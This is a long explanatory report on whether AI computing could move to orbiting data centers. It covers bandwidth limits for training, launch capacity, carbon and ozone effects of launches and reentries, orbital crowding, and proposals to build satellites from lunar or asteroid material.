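The amount of text in each training step matters just as much, because with more tokens per step the racks do more work between rounds of averaging. Van Berkel assumes a million tokens per step, while Meta used up to 16 million to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Sixteen times as much work per byte would raise the cube's speed to 80 exaflops even with today's lasers. With Google's planned lasers as well, the connections would no longer limit the cube's speed, and the flat grid would reach about 1,800 exaflops, close to the speed on the ground.

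Developers can also average less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately for about 500 steps before combining their results. In their experiments, it worked about as well as averaging after every step, but the largest model had 400 million parameters, far fewer than a trillion. Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to averaging across all the machines, and DiLoCo still does this, but much less often.

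Some of the proposed fixes work less well. Putting eight times as many chips in each satellite would shrink the cube from 20 satellites on a side to 10, leaving only a quarter as many links across the middle. Extra satellites that act purely as switches could imitate a ground network, but this would require launching them and aiming many more lasers.

Practical problems are therefore a stronger reason for van Berkel's ten-year doubt than bandwidth, which doesn't justify it alone. A company would have to keep 8,000 satellites in formation a few hundred meters apart, keep 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams on target, and route around every satellite that fails. Nobody has flown even Google's proposed cluster of 81 satellites, which would supply about 8 megawatts at 100 kilowatts each. Van Berkel says that training a leading model already takes tens of megawatts and that the requirement more than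 doubles every year.

### Inference and other work that could leave

Inference mostly avoids this problem. A trillion-parameter model can run on a handful of racks, and van Berkel expects more efficient chips to let it run on one satellite. Each satellite could then answer requests on its own, without fast links to the others. SpaceX's AI1 satellite, which has as many AI chips as a full rack, suits this work. Training now also includes some inference. Developers have a model attempt many problems and then score the answers, and satellites could generate those attempts separately.

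The connection to the ground still limits which jobs are practical in orbit. Turyshev considers a satellite with a 200-gigabit-per-second laser that has a ground station in view a fifth of the time, and assumes that clouds block each of four stations half the time. A 100-kilowatt satellite could then exchange up to 148 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour of computing, and a one-megawatt satellite only 14.8. Adding more ground stations barely helps, because at least one of the four usually has clear sky.

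Turyshev concludes that interactive services tied closely to users or data on Earth are poor candidates for orbit, which seems to contradict van Berkel. For text, van Berkel is probably right. If a chatbot's answer uses a third of a watt-hour and 10 kilobytes of data, that is about 30 megabytes per kilowatt-hour, thousands of times less than the limit for a 100-kilowatt satellite. A constellation that passes data through Starlink also doesn't have to wait for a ground station to come into view. Turyshev's objection is stronger for work that keeps reading from large databases on the ground, which includes much of what ordinary business software does.

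Turyshev's list of suitable jobs includes large simulations, offline video rendering and other work that needs a lot of computing but little data and no quick answer. It also includes training, if the operator loads the data in advance. That conclusion about training covers only the link to Earth, not the links between satellites, which are the basis of van Berkel's objection to training.

The best early use for computers in orbit is processing data that already comes from space. A satellite that discards cloudy pictures before sending the rest down saves scarce transmission time, so its computer can be worth having even if it costs far more than one on the ground. Thummala and Falco give an example, with invented numbers, of software that watches a spacecraft for intruders and has to respond within 250 milliseconds. A data center on the ground would cost a quarter as much as an orbital one,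 but it would take 320 milliseconds, which is too slow. Computers used this way take almost no load off Earth, because most of their work would never have reached a data center on the ground.

### How much of the load could go

Launch capacity is one limit on how much computing could leave Earth. If satellites last five years, a company that launches at a steady rate stops growing its fleet after the fifth year, because every launch then carries replacements. The table compares the size of that fleet with the 108 gigawatts the IEA expects all data centers to draw in 2030. The first two rows use the roughly 145 Starship flights a year that US authorities have cleared and the 52 tons recent flights carried. The third uses Musk's daily flights and 200 tons each, the payload implied by van Berkel's estimate of 50 launches per gigawatt.

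| Launches | Mass per kilowatt | Added each year | Fleet after five years | Share of 2030 load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 flights of 52 tons | 40 kg | 0.19 GW | 0.9 GW | 1% |
| 145 flights of 52 tons | 10 kg | 0.75 GW | 3.8 GW | 3.5% |
| 365 flights of 200 tons | 10 kg | 7.3 GW | 37 GW | 34% |
| Musk's million tons a year | 10 kg | 100 GW | 500 GW | 460% |

All four rows are calculated as if every flight carried computers, although SpaceX also needs Starship for internet satellites and Moon missions. By the IEA's figures, data centers on the ground are adding about 11 gigawatts a year, so even daily full-size flights would not keep up with that growth. Launching a million tons a year would take 5,000 flights of 200 tons each, or about 14 a day.

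The kind of computing also limits how much could move. The United Nations University researchers expect AI to use about two-fifths of data-center electricity in 2030, or 43 gigawatts. If half of that is inference, about 22 gigawatts, a fifth of the total load, could move without any advance in training methods. If large-scale training could also move, the limit would double to 43 gigawatts. The other three-fifths of the electricity goes mostly to storage, websites and business software, and there is little reason to move those off Earth.

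The forecasts therefore imply very different amounts of relief. On Turyshev's assumptions, almost none of Earth's present computing load would move, because only a few kinds of work could ever earn back the cost of launch. If Google is right about launch prices, little would move before the mid-2030s, and how much moved after that would depend on the cost of building satellites. In van Berkel's view, a large share of inference could move, but the training of the biggest models would stay on the ground.

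Only Musk forecasts that most growth in computing will soon happen off Earth, and he has also described "a path to launching 1TW/year from Earth." That would take 10 million tons of satellites a year at his target weight. It would also need buyers, and van Berkel cites a McKinsey projection that the data-center capacity added for AI in 2030 will be well below even 100 gigawatts.

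## What orbital computing still takes from Earth

A computer in orbit still depends on factories and launch sites on Earth, and someone has to replace it after about five years.

### Chips and metals

At 72 AI chips per satellite, a full Starmind constellation would hold 72 million chips. Replacing the satellites every five years would take 14.4 million chips a year. Data centers on the ground also replace their chips every few years, so moving to orbit neither creates nor reduces this demand.

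Chip factories compete with people for resources too, and moving data centers to orbit would not change that. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigating tens of thousands of hectares of farmland while the chip plants kept running, partly on water brought in by truck.

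Without repairs, orbital data centers may need somewhat more chips than those on Earth to do the same work. The engineer Andrew McCalip, interviewed in Engadget's *Orbital AI data centers could work, but they might ruin Earth* (2026), assumed that 9 percent of chips fail each year, which would leave about 62 percent working after five years. The 9 percent figure comes from a Meta study of hardware on the ground, so the rate in orbit is unknown.

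Bulk metal is not a constraint. Even the heaviest fleet considered here would need about 1.4 million tons of satellites a year, and the world smelts about 70 million tons of aluminum in the same time. But owners never recover the materials in their satellites. *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* points out that burning a satellite turns a resource into a thinly spread contaminant.

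### Getting the replacements up

A fleet of a million satellites that each last five years needs 200,000 replacements a year. The table gives the total mass of a year's replacements for SpaceX's 120-kilowatt AI1 and for a larger 175-kilowatt satellite.

| Power per satellite | Mass per year at 10 kg/kW | Mass per year at 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kilowatts | 240,000 tons | 960,000 tons |
| 175 kilowatts | 350,000 tons | 1.4 million tons |

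At 100 tons per flight, that is 2,400 to 14,000 Starship launches a year. Published estimates are similar. Eloise Marais and Connor Barker of University College London calculated that SpaceX would need at least 5,000 a year (Tangermann, *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space*, 2026). *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (2026) cites an estimate of up to 15,300. There were 324 orbital launches worldwide in 2025.

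Each Starship launch burns about 1,030 tons of liquid methane with 3,870 tons of liquid oxygen. Five thousand launches would use around 5 million tons of methane, or about 0.2 percent of the natural gas the world consumes. The methane for one launch contains about 14 gigawatt-hours of energy. If the rocket carries 100 tons of satellites that weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, they deliver that much electricity to their computers in two months. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, they take eight months. Propellant therefore uses a modest amount of energy, even for heavy satellites.

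People near launch sites would notice the change much more. Five thousand Starship flights a year would be 34 times the number US authorities have cleared. Launches close nearby beaches and airspace, and the returning stages make sonic booms. Some of the nuisance would therefore move from towns near data centers to the coast.

### The carbon comparison

Studies comparing the carbon footprints of orbital and ground computing have reached conflicting results. In *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*, Ohs, Stock and colleagues (2025) counted the emissions from making, launching, running and burning up a small computer over five years. A processor at full load caused emissions with the same warming effect as 283 micrograms of carbon dioxide a second on the ground, 445 in orbit after a Starship launch and 566 after a Falcon 9 launch. Putting memory chips in orbit raised their footprint by only about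 a tenth, because nearly all of it comes from manufacturing.

In this study, solar panels had a smaller carbon footprint in orbit than on the ground, at 7.5 grams per kilowatt-hour when launched on a Falcon 9 compared with 14. Orbit came out worse once batteries were included, because the model adds a battery's full footprint to every kilowatt-hour, as if all the electricity passed through one. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit hardly needs a battery. Without batteries in orbit, the processor's total falls to about 109 micrograms a second, well below the figure for the ground.

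The same model also makes orbit look better than it is. It leaves out radiators and assumes that orbital panels produce 1,367 watts per square meter, which is all the sunlight that hits them. Real panels deliver less than a quarter of that, so a real satellite would need much more panel area.

In *Orbital AI Computing*, Sarwar, Jiang and Chen (2026) applied the same tool to an NVIDIA server with eight H100 chips and got 162 to 198 grams per kilowatt-hour in orbit and 34 on the ground. But their results imply about 173 kilograms of emissions per kilogram launched on a Falcon 9, while Ohs and colleagues give 52. Sarwar's group reports reproducing the original results exactly, so the threefold difference is hard to explain.

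*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* estimates that launching a 10-kilogram, 2-kilowatt computer would release 330 to 630 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while running it on Earth with electricity from natural gas would release about 8,000 kilograms every year. However, the launch figure covers only the exhaust, and the satellite's mass of 5 kilograms per kilowatt is half of Musk's target.

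A simpler calculation avoids most of these problems. It multiplies Ohs and colleagues' estimate of emissions per kilogram launched by the satellite's mass per kilowatt, then divides by the electricity the computers use in five years. It excludes emissions from manufacturing the satellite.

| Source of power | Grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh |
|---|---|
| Orbit, 10 kg/kW | 8 (Starship) to 12 (Falcon 9) |
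| Orbit, 40 kg/kW | 31 (Starship) to 47 (Falcon 9) |
| Ground solar panels with batteries | 34 |
| US grid | about 310 |
| Natural gas | 500 |

The US figure comes from Carbon Trust's *Data centres in space*, which estimates that a 5-gigawatt data center on that grid would emit 13.5 million tons a year. The same data center would emit almost nothing on a Nordic grid. An orbital data center therefore looks much better than one powered by a gas plant and roughly equal to one powered by a solar farm with batteries. The figure for the solar farm is too high because it spreads the panels' footprint over five years, although they last for decades.

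According to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, developers who can't get a grid connection choose some mix of gas, solar and batteries on their own site. An orbital data center cuts emissions substantially if it replaces the gas, but little or not at all if it replaces solar panels the developer would otherwise have built.

### Exhaust in the upper atmosphere

Carbon dioxide is probably the smaller part of a rocket's effect on the climate. All the orbital launches of 2024 emitted about 0.4 million tons of it, or 0.04 percent of aviation's total, according to Impakter's *Data centres in space*. Burning the methane for 5,000 Starship launches a year would add about 14 million tons annually, under 2 percent of aviation's total.

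Soot is more worrying because rockets release it far above the weather. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but in the stratosphere, which contains most of the ozone, it can stay for years, absorbing sunlight and warming the air around it. Methane generally burns cleaner than the kerosene in a Falcon 9, but researchers still know little about how much soot Starship leaves at each altitude. The Space Review's *Space launch and reentry environmental concerns are real, but can be mitigated* argues that newer rockets like Starship could fly more often and still do less damage. That may be true per ton of cargo, but Marais and Barker estimate that the full constellation would raise total launch emissions to more than 150 times their 2025 level.

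Anything that comes back from orbit also makes nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. The shock wave in front of the object heats the air until nitrogen and oxygen react. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* cites an estimate that about 95 percent of the spaceflight industry's nitrogen oxides in 2019 came from reentry, but its own model omits them for lack of data.

Reusing rockets doesn't avoid nitrogen oxide emissions from reentry, because a Starship that returns in one piece also heats the air. Ohs and colleagues assume 0.4 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of returning mass, but they count only the cargo for Starship launches. At their rate, 350,000 tons of satellites reentering each year would produce 140,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. If the rate also holds for ships that survive, 5,000 returning upper stages of about 85 tons each would add another 170,000 tons.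 Marais and Barker found that Starships could emit as much in a year as a European country. They based part of their estimate on the Space Shuttle because SpaceX has not published the data they needed.

### What burning satellites leave behind

Metal from spacecraft is already in the stratosphere. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy and colleagues, 2023) reports that air sampled below 19 kilometers contained metals that had vaporized more than 50 kilometers up. About a tenth of the sulfuric acid droplets sampled contained these metals. Murphy and colleagues found no definite harm, but suggested that the metals might change how ice and acid crystals form.

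Aluminum is the main concern because satellites contain so much of it. Christopher Maloney and colleagues, working with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), simulated 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide entering the upper atmosphere each year. They chose that amount to represent about 60,000 satellites in low orbit by 2040, and tried different particle sizes and reentry locations. NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025) reports that 20,000 to 40,000 tons built up in the simulations at altitudes of 10 to 30 kilometers, mostly away from the tropics. Temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere near the South Pole changed by about 1.5 °C, and the winter winds circling the pole slowed by 10 percent.

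In the simulation, slower polar winds led to a smaller ozone hole, but the model did not include ozone chemistry on alumina particles, and Maloney called the study a "baby step." Egan, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined that chemistry in *Modelling impacts of aluminium from ablated space debris on atmospheric chemistry*. They expect the particles to help turn stable chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone. Under pessimistic but reasonable assumptions, the damage to the ozone layer could be significant. However, nobody has measured the reaction rates, and a coating of sulfuric acid could make the particles much less active.

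A million data centers would release far more alumina than NOAA simulated. AGU's *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole* (2024) puts the aluminum oxides produced by a 250-kilogram satellite at about 30 kilograms. At that rate, burning 350,000 to 1.4 million tons of satellites a year would produce 42,000 to 168,000 tons of alumina, about 4 to 17 times the 10,000 tons NOAA simulated. Van Berkel overstates the gap by comparing NOAA's 10,000 tons of alumina with the million tons of satellites Musk aims to launch each year, a ratio of 100. Burning a million tons of satellites would produce about 120,000 tons of alumina, or 12 times NOAA's amount.

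But the conversion may be too low, because it assumes that only about a fifth of the aluminum becomes oxide particles. If all of it did, the amounts would be nearly five times higher. Creatives Unite's *A new space race could turn our atmosphere into a 'crematorium'* (2026) estimates that a million satellites could cause about a million tons of alumina to accumulate. In NOAA's simulation, the air held two to four years' worth of emissions at once, so a million tons would accumulate only if the satellites were heavy or a larger share of their aluminum turned into particles.

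Multiplying NOAA's temperature and wind changes by 4 or 17 would not give a reliable forecast:

- The effect on climate depends on particle size. Bernlochner, Nützel and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis of radiative effects of alumina particles from spacecraft re-entries*, found that particles about 10 nanometers in radius generally warm the planet and particles ten times larger usually cool it. In both cases, this is the opposite of the best estimate from Maloney's group.
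- Crowded particles collide and stick together more often. Larger clumps fall faster, so doubling the emissions should less than double the amount in the air, while also changing its effect on sunlight.
- The stratosphere has a limited supply of sulfuric acid. More particles could mean a thinner coating on each, leaving more bare surface for the reactions that damage ozone.

The effect of a full constellation could therefore be smaller than simple scaling suggests, or much worse.

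### Other ways to dispose of a satellite

Companies design satellites to burn up completely so that no pieces hit anyone on the ground. According to *Space Sustainability* (2026), these design choices can leave more metal in the air.

Under the plan SpaceX filed in May 2026, about 40,000 of the 200,000 satellites retired each year would definitely burn up. The other 160,000, which orbit higher, could go to disposal orbits instead if the FCC allows it, so 200,000 reentries a year is an upper limit. If only 40,000 burned up, they would emit about 8,000 to 34,000 tons of alumina a year, or roughly one to three times what NOAA simulated.

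Disposal orbits around Earth would fill with dead satellites that stay there for centuries. Sending satellites into orbit around the Sun instead takes much more propellant, and one that has failed can't do it.

SpaceX's offer to start small and measure the effects is sensible, but the company could have hundreds of thousands of satellites in orbit before researchers had clear results. The first satellites would burn up about five years after launch, and the particles take years to settle.

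### Competition in orbit

Other people already use the orbits with the most sunlight. Many of the satellites that monitor crops, ice and weather fly in sun-synchronous orbits at 600 to 900 kilometers, where SpaceX wants to put much of its constellation. In Mongabay's *Rush to put AI data centers in space poses poorly understood dangers* (2026), Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina, says that a million satellites would be "completely unsafe for collisions."

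Adding a million satellites to the 16,000 active in 2026 would multiply the number of pairs that could collide by about 4,000, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of satellites. The danger would increase far less than that, because one operator can arrange its satellites in rings where neighbors move in the same direction at nearly the same speed. Satellites that have stopped responding are a more serious danger. If 1 percent of the constellation failed in place, 10,000 uncontrolled satellites would drift across other operators' paths. Air resistance usually removes dead satellites within years or a couple of decades below 600 kilometers, but at 1,000 kilometers it can take centuries.

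Marcy counts more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimeters across in low orbit. A one-kilogram piece hitting at 10 kilometers per second carries 50 million joules, about as much as 12 kilograms of TNT. Each collision makes more fragments, which can cause more collisions, a process called the Kessler syndrome. Nobody has a practical way to clean up after such a chain reaction.

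SpaceX steers its satellites automatically to avoid collisions, which has worked well so far. Its roughly 7,000 Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2025, by the company's count. At the same rate per satellite, a million satellites would together make more than one maneuver every second. Other operators would have to plan around satellites whose paths keep changing.

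Orbital data centers also compete for radio frequencies, although less than one might expect from their number, because most of their traffic would travel by laser. Unintended radio noise may be harder to control. Van Berkel shows that the LOFAR radio telescope picked up signals leaking from Starlink satellites at frequencies the satellites do not use for communication. *Forecasting the occupancy of satellite megaconstellations in SKA observations* (2026) looks at how often satellites will cross the view of the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope under construction. The planned constellations it considers total about 53,000 satellites, a twentieth as many as Starmind. Each data center's radiators would also give off their heat as infrared light, a further problem for infrared astronomy.

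Orbital data centers would also change the night sky. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026) models a million SpaceX data centers and finds that scattered light would brighten the sky's background by only about 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The individual satellites matter more. Half of them would follow the line between day and night, so they'd be visible only in twilight, when astronomers search for asteroids approaching from the Sun's direction. Frommer's *Orbital data centers could outshine the Milky Way* describes bright rings of satellites after sunset that could also disturb wildlife.

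The model's creators call SpaceX's brightness target of magnitude 7 optimistic for such large satellites. An AI1 needs about 680 square meters of panel, compared with Marcy's figure of about 105 for a Starlink. If both reflected light equally well, the data center would be two magnitudes brighter than a Starlink, or between 4 and 5.5, and easy to see from a dark place. Its higher orbit would dim it by perhaps one magnitude. SpaceX has already dimmed its Starlinks with measures like visors, but it would have to do considerably better to meet its target.

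### Burdens removed, moved and added

The table sorts these effects for each gigawatt of computing placed in orbit instead of on the ground. The ranges are for satellites of 10 to 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and the alumina figures assume that every satellite burns up.

| | Burden | Amount per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from Earth | Electricity for computers | 8.8 terawatt-hours a year |
| | Land for solar farms | about 75 km² |
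| | Waste heat | 1 gigawatt, or 3 with nuclear power |
| | Water for cooling and power plants | depends on the site |
| Moved | Noise and disruption | from data-center towns to launch sites |
| | Air pollution | from power plants to the upper atmosphere |
| | Crowding | from power grids to useful orbits |
| Added | Starship launches | 20 to 80 a year |
| | Alumina from reentry | 240 to 960 tons a year |
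| | Satellites in the night sky | about 8,300 |
| Unchanged | Chip manufacturing | about 600,000 AI chips every five years |

Moving computation to orbit mostly removes local burdens, which a town can refuse or charge for, and adds global ones. A village far from any data center would gain no water or electricity from the move, but it would share in any harm to the ozone layer and the night sky.

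Even a small amount of orbital computing would add noticeably to these burdens. Egan and colleagues assume that spacecraft burning up in the atmosphere now release about 350 tons of aluminum-rich particles a year. One gigawatt of computing in orbit, less than 2 percent of what data centers used in 2025, could add between two-thirds of that amount and nearly three times as much. Making the satellites from lunar material would avoid most of the launches, but it would keep their metal out of the atmosphere only if old satellites never reentered it.

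## Building the machines from material found in space

As long as Earth's factories make the panels and chips, computing in space can grow only as fast as industry on Earth does. Musk's goal of launching a terawatt of satellites a year would take 10 million tons of them, and people or robots would first have to mine, refine and assemble every ton on the ground. The middle claim, that most growth in computing will happen off Earth, might hold for some years even if satellites are built on Earth. The strong claim could not hold, because machines that need Earth's mines and factories cannot leave Earth undisturbed. In the long run, both claims depend on building satellites from material already in space.

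### The energy needed to leave

An object has to move at 11.2 kilometers per second to escape Earth's gravity, but only 2.38 to escape the Moon's. The energy per kilogram is half the square of the speed:

- Earth: ½ × 11,200² ≈ 63 million joules, or 63 megajoules
- Moon: ½ × 2,380² ≈ 2.8 megajoules

Because the Moon also has no air to slow things down, an electric launcher called a mass driver could use magnets to accelerate a satellite along a track to escape speed, without a rocket.

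The difference is even larger in practice, because a rocket spends most of its energy lifting its own fuel. A Starship carrying 100 tons burns about 500 megajoules of methane per kilogram of cargo just to reach low orbit. A mass driver that lost half its energy would use less than 6 megajoules per kilogram. A satellite weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt could generate the energy used to launch it in about 16 hours.

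A mass driver would save much more by avoiding the cost of building and servicing a huge fleet of rockets than by using cheap energy. Patrick Suermann, a construction scientist at Texas A&M University, says in Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that fuel is the most expensive part of a launch. But a Starship's propellant probably costs around $1 million, or $10 per kilogram of cargo, a tenth of SpaceX's target price.

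A satellite traveling from the Moon to Earth would arrive too fast for a low orbit. It would have to slow down by about 3 kilometers per second, more than the speed it needed to leave the Moon. Satellites launched from the Moon are therefore better suited to high orbits or to orbits around the Sun. They would avoid the crowded region near Earth, but users would wait longer for a response.

### Factories on the Moon

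In the 1970s, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed using mass drivers to send lunar material to factories in space, which would build solar power stations and homes for people. He expected people to do much of the work. He estimated that an orbiting colony would need more than 10,000 people to pay for itself, according to *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016).

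A paper in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* proposed a lunar plant that would copy itself every 90 days, importing four tons of specialized or labor-intensive parts from Earth for each copy. Seven doublings would take less than two years and only about 500 tons of imported parts, and the resulting plants would send 300,000 tons of material a year into space.

In August 2026, Musk told SpaceX's investors about a version run by robots. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the robots would extract aluminum, titanium and silicon from the Moon's soil and build satellites there, while chips and some other materials would come from Earth. According to SpaceQ, the lunar factories would make the heavy parts, which are the solar arrays and radiators.

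Musk wrote in a post quoted by Hot Air (2026) that this could add more than 100 terawatts of computing a year. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a lower forecast of "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth" from a lunar presence.

At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, 100 terawatts of satellites would weigh a billion tons, about 14 times the world's yearly output of aluminum. Launching them from the Moon in one year would take an average of 90 gigawatts before losses, more than all the world's data centers drew in 2025.

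The chips are a harder problem. SpaceX's planned chip venture, Terafab, has a long-term goal of producing one terawatt of computing hardware a year, so 100 terawatts of satellites would need the output of a hundred Terafabs. On Earth, those factories would compete with people for enormous amounts of electricity and water. SpaceX's plan would move production of most of the satellites' weight off Earth, but building more satellites would still depend on Earth.

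Even the first lunar factory is probably at least a decade away. cislunarspace.cn's *SpaceX and xAI Propose Lunar Electromagnetic Catapults* (2026) cites an American think tank's estimate that a commercially viable mass driver could be ready by the mid-2030s with enough funding. Before then, SpaceX would have to deal with sharp, clinging dust that degrades solar panels and nights that last two weeks. NASA plans to complete a lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032, which would help with the nights. According to Reuters, SpaceX's prospectus warns that orbital computing and lunar industry might not become commercially viable.

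### What a factory cannot make for itself

Engineers call the share of its own parts that a factory can make its closure. With 80 percent closure, a fifth of the mass of each new factory still has to come from Earth, as *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) explains. Imports then limit growth:

new factory mass per year = imported mass per year / (1 − closure)

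Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles requires launching about four kilograms to low Earth orbit. If SpaceX launched a million tons a year and sent all of it to the Moon, about 250,000 tons would arrive.

| Closure | Factory built per ton imported | New factory per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 ton | 250,000 tons |
| 80% | 5 tons | 1.25 million tons |
| 99% | 100 tons | 25 million tons |
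| 99.99% | 10,000 tons | 2.5 billion tons |

If lunar industry makes most of what it needs, each shipment from Earth supports much more industry, but the industry can grow exponentially without larger shipments only if it makes everything it needs (100 percent closure). Metzger and colleagues found in their model that even tiny computer chips become too expensive to launch within a few decades if none are ever made on the Moon.

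The bulky parts of a satellite are the most plausible early products. Lunar soil is roughly 20 percent silicon and 10 percent aluminum by weight, according to *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun*, an investor newsletter. A fairly simple factory could turn the soil into frames, wires, glass and basic solar cells.

Advanced chips need silicon thousands of times purer than the silicon in solar cells, which can contain about one impurity atom in 100,000. Chipmakers then add traces of dopants, elements like boron and phosphorus that control how the silicon conducts electricity. Earth could supply dopants for a long time because chips need so little of them. The chipmaking equipment would be much harder to produce in space. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, weigh about 150 tons each and contain around 100,000 parts from hundreds of suppliers. A lunar industry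 with full closure would need to make all of those parts, and the machines that make them.

Researchers disagree about whether the Moon has all the materials needed to build the machines. Metzger and colleagues think it does, because ice near its poles contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, which are scarce elsewhere on the surface. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that making every part from local material, known as full closure, also requires material from asteroids. It adds that closure favors simple designs, which is a problem for an industry whose main product is computing. Crude, locally made chips could control a digger, but using them for AI would take more energy per calculation, and so more panels and radiators.

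### Experiments with lunar soil

Extracting oxygen is the most developed process. In the 1990s, NASA scientists heated small samples of lunar soil from the Apollo missions in hydrogen, which removed oxygen from the soil by forming water. Metzger and colleagues report that NASA and its partners field-tested larger oxygen plants on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010. In 2023, NASA extracted oxygen from simulated lunar soil in a vacuum chamber, using a laser to supply the heat that sunlight would provide on the Moon.

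That year, Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells from simulated soil. Its reactor melts the soil and passes an electric current through it to separate iron, silicon and aluminum from the oxygen. The company said it could purify the silicon to more than 99.999 percent, which is pure enough for a solar cell but not nearly pure enough for an advanced chip.

These experiments support the chemistry behind the bulky parts, but they don't show that machines could mine, refine, manufacture and repair for years without people nearby. Nobody has yet run a factory on the Moon.

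### Mining asteroids

Asteroids have almost no gravity, so lifting material off them takes very little energy. Bardi suggests them as a source of iron, nickel and manganese, and SpaceX's prospectus lists asteroid mining among its future markets. Even if only a third of its material were usable, an asteroid about 3 kilometers across could supply the 10 billion tons needed for satellites with a total power of 1,000 terawatts, which is 50 times the power people now use from all sources.

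Robots mining the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, would get much less help from people than robots on the Moon. People on Earth can operate a lunar robot despite a delay of about 2.5 seconds, but a signal to Ceres, the belt's largest object, takes 15 to 31 minutes each way. Robots in the belt would therefore need to handle surprises on their own. Sunlight at Ceres is also 13 percent as strong as at Earth, so solar panels there would need about eight times the area to produce the same power.

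Two spacecraft have brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material, most of what has been collected so far. If all mining machines came from Earth, the industry would grow only as fast as people could launch them, so rapid growth would require factories that copy themselves.

### Factories that copy themselves

A 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would make another 100 tons of factory each year. Robots would mine the soil, melt some of it into paving slabs, and assemble and repair the machinery. The design assumed nearly complete automation, though robots would not be able to do most of this work for decades.

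*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an example from one of the study's working groups, which wanted a million tons of solar cells. A 100-ton lunar plant that never copied itself would need 6,000 years to make them. If the number of plants doubled every year instead, there would be more than 8,000 after 13 years, and together they could make the cells in about nine months.

Metzger and colleagues propose starting much smaller, with about 8 tons of diggers, chemical plants, 3D printers and humanoid robots. The first machines this equipment builds are cruder and 2.5 times heavier than the originals because they contain poor alloys. Each generation makes better machines than the last, until the sixth needs nothing from Earth. People operate the robots at first, but by the end the robots learn tasks by trial and error. In the slower version of the plan, 12 tons of equipment, landed over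 about 20 years, grow into 156 tons with 60 robots. In the faster version, 41 tons grow into 40,000 tons with 100,000 robots.

The resulting industry would send six spacecraft to the asteroid belt, each carrying 12 tons of equipment. Metzger and colleagues assume that it would triple in size every year and use more energy than the United States within 11 years.

This model assumes, rather than shows, that industry on the Moon can eventually make all its own parts. Its targets for the share of electronics made on the Moon rise from 90 to 95, 99 and finally 100 percent, and it assumes that robots will eventually build lithography machines there as easily as people do on Earth. It also assumes faster 3D printing than commercial machines could manage at the time. At those machines' speeds, each generation of equipment could take 10 years instead of two.

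Nobody has tried this because nobody knows how to build the seed, not because launching it would cost too much. Putting 48 tons in low orbit, enough to land 12 tons on the Moon, would cost about $160 million at Falcon 9's list price, not counting the landers. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes an easier compromise, in which factories make simple parts locally and import the complicated machinery, but those factories would still depend on Earth.

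### Taking Mercury apart

The most ambitious proposal would turn the planet Mercury into solar collectors. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) studied how easily a civilization could send probes to other galaxies, and proposed the collectors to power the launches. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication, and to automate any task. Under these assumptions, a project's size is not in itself an obstacle, given enough time and energy.

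*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of a paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, describes how machines would launch material from Mercury to build a swarm of solar satellites. Energy from the swarm would power more mining, which would produce more satellites. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that this could take the planet apart in about 31 years.

The plan depends on this feedback because pulling Mercury completely apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. The sunlight falling on Mercury would take more than 300,000 years to supply that much energy, while the Sun's whole output would take about 80 minutes.

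Waste heat is a serious problem for the 31-year schedule. If heat equal to a tenth of the lifting energy ended up in the ground, spread evenly over Mercury and over the 31 years, the surface would have to reach about 2,300 °C to radiate it away, far above the melting point of rock. Keeping the surface below 500 °C would stretch the project to roughly 4,000 years, unless the machines could shed their heat somewhere else. A machine economy would not need a whole planet until it was vastly larger than today's. The Mercury project is an upper limit on what self-replication might do, and its timetable is not a forecast.

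### Growth on Earth comes first

The first robots, chip plants and rockets for any of these projects would come from Earth. If AI can automate factories on the Moon, it can also automate them on Earth, where air, water, roads and suppliers make the work much easier. Industry on Earth would therefore probably speed up first.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast industry could grow if AI could do all the work people do, including operating robots. He used US government tables showing what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment each one owns. He calculated that if these industries reinvested everything they made, their total output would, at the fastest, double about once a year. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take 20 months, and without fossil fuels it would take closer to two years.

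The estimate uses 2017 production methods, which Binder thinks makes it conservative. But it assumes that every essential task can be automated before long, and that governments let companies build.

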